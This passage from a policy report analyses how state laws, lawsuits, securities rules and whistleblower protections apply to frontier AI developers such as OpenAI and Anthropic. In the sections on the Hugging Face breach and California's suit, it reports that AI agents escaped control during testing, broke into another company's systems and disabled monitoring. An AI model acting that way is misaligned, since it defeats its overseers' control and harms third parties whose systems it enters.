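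An honest mistake might not have been a complete defence, because the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failures to follow the framework. OpenAI could have been liable for a sincere misreading if a judge had found that the framework's wording clearly required the safeguards, though the judge could have set a low penalty.

No lawsuit or public finding appears to have followed. The attorney general's office may have investigated and accepted OpenAI's explanation, or it may never have investigated. No developer is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53 in its first eleven months, and the European Commission is not known to have fined a model provider since its powers began in August. Four months is very little time for a European investigation. California has had longer, and a complaint about a named model with a published framework was probably among the easiest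 cases it will get.

### Why enforceable promises may shrink

A law that makes companies keep their promises but lets them decide what to promise gives their lawyers a reason to recommend promising less. The complaint could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law only because the company had written down a demanding requirement. A company that had promised no safeguards against misalignment could not have been accused of omitting them.

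In February, critics could treat OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the policy that SB 53 obliged the company to follow. In May, OpenAI published a separate, narrower Frontier Governance Framework to cover its legal duties, and it now describes the Preparedness Framework as covering practices that go beyond those duties. Anthropic has made a similar division between its legal duties and its other practices.

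There is an innocent explanation for this. A legal document has to cover the subjects that regulators list and use their definitions. A company may want to try a new safeguard without asking its lawyers whether failure would be an offence, and it might stop publishing ambitious ideas if each one carried legal risk. With two documents, OpenAI can keep its more ambitious practices public. The timing, three months after the complaint, is suggestive but does not show that the complaint was the reason.

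The effect on enforcement is much the same whatever the motive. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, it could now argue that the law did not require it to follow that framework.

The defence might fail because SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that description rather well. The attorney general could argue that a company cannot escape the duty by giving a second document the official label. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework covering ten subjects, and that it has published one.

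The ban on misleading statements provides another route, because it applies to anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it tests every model in a certain way but had stopped doing so, the state could sue over the false statement without proving that the framework was binding. In Illinois, auditors will have to check compliance with a similar ban. But a company can protect itself by writing "we aim to test" instead of "we test", and readers would then learn less about what it does.

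Legislators can limit how much companies weaken their frameworks by setting minimum content. SB 53 does this weakly, since it lists the subjects to cover but lets developers decide what to say about them. New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects, which gives its new office grounds to object if a framework becomes too thin. The European approach limits weakening the most, because a developer that promises less still has the same duty to reduce the risk.

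### Congress and the state laws

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, and Democrat Lori Trahan was among its original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill draws on a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with heavier duties for larger developers.

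Whether the bill covers a company depends partly on how much the company invests in AI research and development, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This could close the gap in the state laws for well-funded start-ups with little revenue.

On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, endorsed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers. It was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, though the company backed only parts of the bill. OpenAI gives up less by supporting the requirement than it might seem, because Illinois will require an audit from 2028 anyway.

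The harder dispute is about what happens to the state laws. The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and accused many of them of being captive to special interests, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

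Levi and colleagues warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that the three states use the same template. The second description seems more accurate for frontier developers, because the states share thresholds and the same ten subjects. One well-written framework should therefore satisfy all three, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three main deadlines. The patchwork argument will get stronger if later states depart from the template. Lawmakers in California and Illinois evidently take it seriously, because both laws prevent cities in their states from regulating frontier developers separately.

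All three states also allow for deferring to federal rules that are at least as strict. California and New York can let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's. Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole Act, but only if those rules include equivalent audits. A strong federal law would therefore cause little conflict. The states and their allies object to the possibility that Congress will replace their laws with weaker ones, or forbid them to add rules when new dangers appear.

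The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

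## Enforcement through courts, investors and employees

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are decades older than SB 53. General laws like these do not require a developer to write or follow a safety policy, but they do forbid businesses from misleading customers or investors. A company may therefore be held liable for describing its precautions falsely, even if nobody could have forced it to take them.

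### Misleading the public about safety

In American consumer law, a statement is usually deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their choices. This resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but it covers businesses of every kind and is not limited to catastrophic risk. EPIC, an American privacy group, said that "No law has an AI exemption" when it welcomed Florida's suit against OpenAI.

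Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. The state accuses the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI deceptively presented the product as safe without adequately disclosing these risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI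 over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

These suits are mostly about what a chatbot tells its users, rather than the decision to build AGI. But some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. In September, Florida asked for a temporary order against developing models without independent oversight, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Such an order would be close to a training licence, which no American safety law requires. A judge would first have to accept that misleading claims about a chatbot justify controlling future training runs,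 which seems hard to argue.

California's case deals more directly with how OpenAI develops its models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The nuisance claim instead alleges that the tests endangered the public. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified.

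The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation it proves (EconoTimes, *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches*, 2026). That is 1/400 of the maximum under SB 53, but a court may count every misleading message as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. Settlements can be larger. Shortly before the eight states sued OpenAI, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

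During the investigation, according to the state, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those incidents may have been minor. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). But the state can ask a judge to enforce its subpoenas, and watchdog groups have no similar way to compel answers.

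### Misleading investors

Securities law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements about matters a reasonable investor would consider important, which can include safety. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it had already identified a safety problem in the plane's flight-control software. In 2022 Boeing, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, paid $200 million to settle the agency's charge that it had misled investors.

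The law is stricter about the documents a company files to sell shares to the public. Once the filing takes effect, investors who buy the shares can recover losses from the company if the filing contained an important falsehood or left out something it had to include. They don't have to prove the company meant to mislead them. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover.

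Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's S-1 filing warns investors about risks involving human extinction, the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's reputation. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to host outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but to take the other steps in its plan for pacing frontier development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz thinks the company is playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

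Disclosures like these protect Anthropic at least as much as they protect anyone else. Investors who lose money in an AI disaster could hardly claim they weren't warned, and those who expected Anthropic to slow down alone can read in the filing that it won't. The filing is still useful evidence for outsiders of how far Anthropic's commitments go, because the company had a legal reason not to exaggerate them.

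Investors' losses are also a poor measure of public harm. Bhaskar Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 69,800 words to risks to investors and barely covers risks to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus for the public (Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

### Why vague aspirations escape

Courts generally dismiss claims over "puffery", meaning boasts so general that no reasonable person would rely on them. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit that Hewlett-Packard's shareholders brought after its chief executive broke an ethics code the company had publicly promoted. The judges considered the code aspirational, since it set out how staff should behave without guaranteeing that they all would.

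It would be hard to prove that a developer was lying when it said it was committed to building AGI for everyone's benefit. A claim that it had tested a model for biological risks before release would be easier to disprove, because a single set of records might show that it hadn't.

Promises and opinions are harder cases. A broken promise is normally deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it when making it. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would therefore make a weak case, since the company announced the change and there is no sign that the promise was insincere in 2023. An opinion such as "we believe the risk is low" can mislead investors if the company does not believe it or omits facts that undermine it. A developer that published such an opinion while hiding that its own safety team had concluded the opposite could be liable for misleading investors.

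### Who can bring a case

A false statement has no legal consequence unless someone with standing sues over it. The main possibilities are these.

| Complaint | Who can usually sue | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| The company deceived consumers | A state attorney general; in California, also anyone who lost money or property because of it | People who fear the product but have lost nothing |
| The company misled investors | People who traded its shares; the SEC | The public |
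| A charity abandoned its purpose | The attorney general; its directors; occasionally a donor | The people the charity is meant to serve |
| The company caused an accident | Those it harmed | People it endangered but did not harm |

#### Musk's suit over OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable mission by turning the organization into a profit-making business. Attorneys general normally enforce a charity's purpose, so a donor's right to do so can be challenged. Musk named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a party, but Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025).

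In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit against OpenAI (Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), apparently because he had waited too long to sue. If so, the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and an attorney general could still raise the question. No later ruling appears to have revived Musk's claims. The trial still helped outsiders by producing the sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety committee.

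#### The private suit over Hugging Face

Hugging Face had the most obvious right to sue over the July breach. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, instead asked for a public record of everything the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences.

A small non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued on 29 September because Hugging Face had not. LASST brought the case in its own name, and not as a class action for a group of victims. Its argument has three steps:

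1. California's computer crime law forbids anyone to knowingly access a computer system, or cause someone to access it, without permission. LASST says OpenAI did this through its agents.
2. Since January 2026, a company that develops or uses an AI has been unable to defend itself in California by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".
3. LASST can sue under the Unfair Competition Law because its staff spent dozens of hours on the incident that they would have spent on other projects.

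The claim to standing has some precedent. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a medical association sue an insurer, partly because the association's staff had diverted time to dealing with the insurer's policy.

The word "knowingly" may be a bigger obstacle. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, and the ban on blaming the AI does not prove that the company knew. LASST can point to the warnings in May and June and to OpenAI's decision to resume the tests in July. LASST also cites METR's finding that some agents, in their written reasoning, described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical". It is unclear whether a court would treat a model's reasoning as evidence of what the company knew.

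LASST is suing for an injunction against further break-ins, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny. No court appears to have ruled on it.

OpenAI's terms of use would also make it harder for its own customers to bring a class action. After attackers breached the analytics company Mixpanel in November 2025, consumers and businesses sued both Mixpanel and OpenAI. According to the law firm blog Alston Privacy, OpenAI argued that its terms required each user to go to private arbitration separately. People who have never accepted the terms would not have this problem.

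### What employees can reveal

Many of these cases depend on facts that only the staff know. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI then released most former employees from these agreements.

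The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous channels to their boards and to regulators, and not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels failed.

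California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

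The protection is narrow and does not cover going to the press or engineers who work on something else. Those engineers may still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a breach of law to the government. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework, so reporting that it did so should qualify. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a large case, which gives staff a financial reason to report that their company lied to investors.

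Employees can also act without any of these channels by resigning and voicing their concerns, as two did in autumn 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but considered current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports.

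A regulator could do little with either warning alone, because "irresponsible" and "broken" do not identify a rule that anyone violated. But the person who led the writing of a company's safety reports would be a valuable witness in a case about whether those reports were true. Employees' public warnings can also appear in lawsuits. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

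### Harms too large or too slow for damages

The threat of damages works best when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose that skipping a precaution creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so for society, a $5 billion precaution that prevents it is worth buying. But a company worth $1.4 trillion, OpenAI's reported valuation in September, can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is only $1.4 billion, so it saves money by skipping the precaution. A disaster that kills most people may also leave nobody able to sue.

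As a partial remedy, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts add punitive damages for the larger risk when carelessness causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. A company would then pay for near misses while it still had the money. But the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. For a breach that did $10 million of damage, a court could seldom add $100 million, even if the breach had nearly caused a catastrophe.

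Other harms take too long to prove. Asbestos victims often fell ill decades after exposure, and many manufacturers went bankrupt before paying them all. If a model gradually weakened people's judgement, or helped an attacker who hid their methods, a court might struggle to establish that the model caused the harm. Even ordinary cases are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024 and lost it 21 months later. A frontier developer releasing a major model every 110 days could release about six in that time.

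An injunction can deal with some of these problems, because a court can issue one before the worst harm happens. It is also binding, since a judge can punish a breach as contempt. But the judge still needs evidence of danger and may not be well placed to decide how to contain a frontier model.

### Whether lawsuits make companies say less

OpenAI's openness after the breach helped those who sued it. LASST took much of its account from the technical report OpenAI published in August, and California cites the company's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring. A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably conclude that a shorter report would have reduced OpenAI's legal risk.

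Consumer law adds to this temptation because it is usually easier to sue over a false statement than over silence. Similarly, the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that shareholders could not use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for merely keeping quiet, unless its silence made something else it said misleading. However, a company can be liable for leaving legally required information out of a share prospectus.

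Withholding information is also risky for developers. California lists OpenAI's refusal to provide detailed information among its grievances, and an incident may look worse in court if the company never explained it. There is also little direct evidence that lawsuits have made AI developers publish less. But the risk of being sued does give them a reason to publish less, and that reason is probably strongest for voluntary reports about accidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

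When an aircraft crashes in the United States, federal investigators publish their conclusions about the cause, but no one may use their report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still sue, and their lawyers can use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI incidents would let developers explain their mistakes to investigators more freely, if another law required them to report the incidents.
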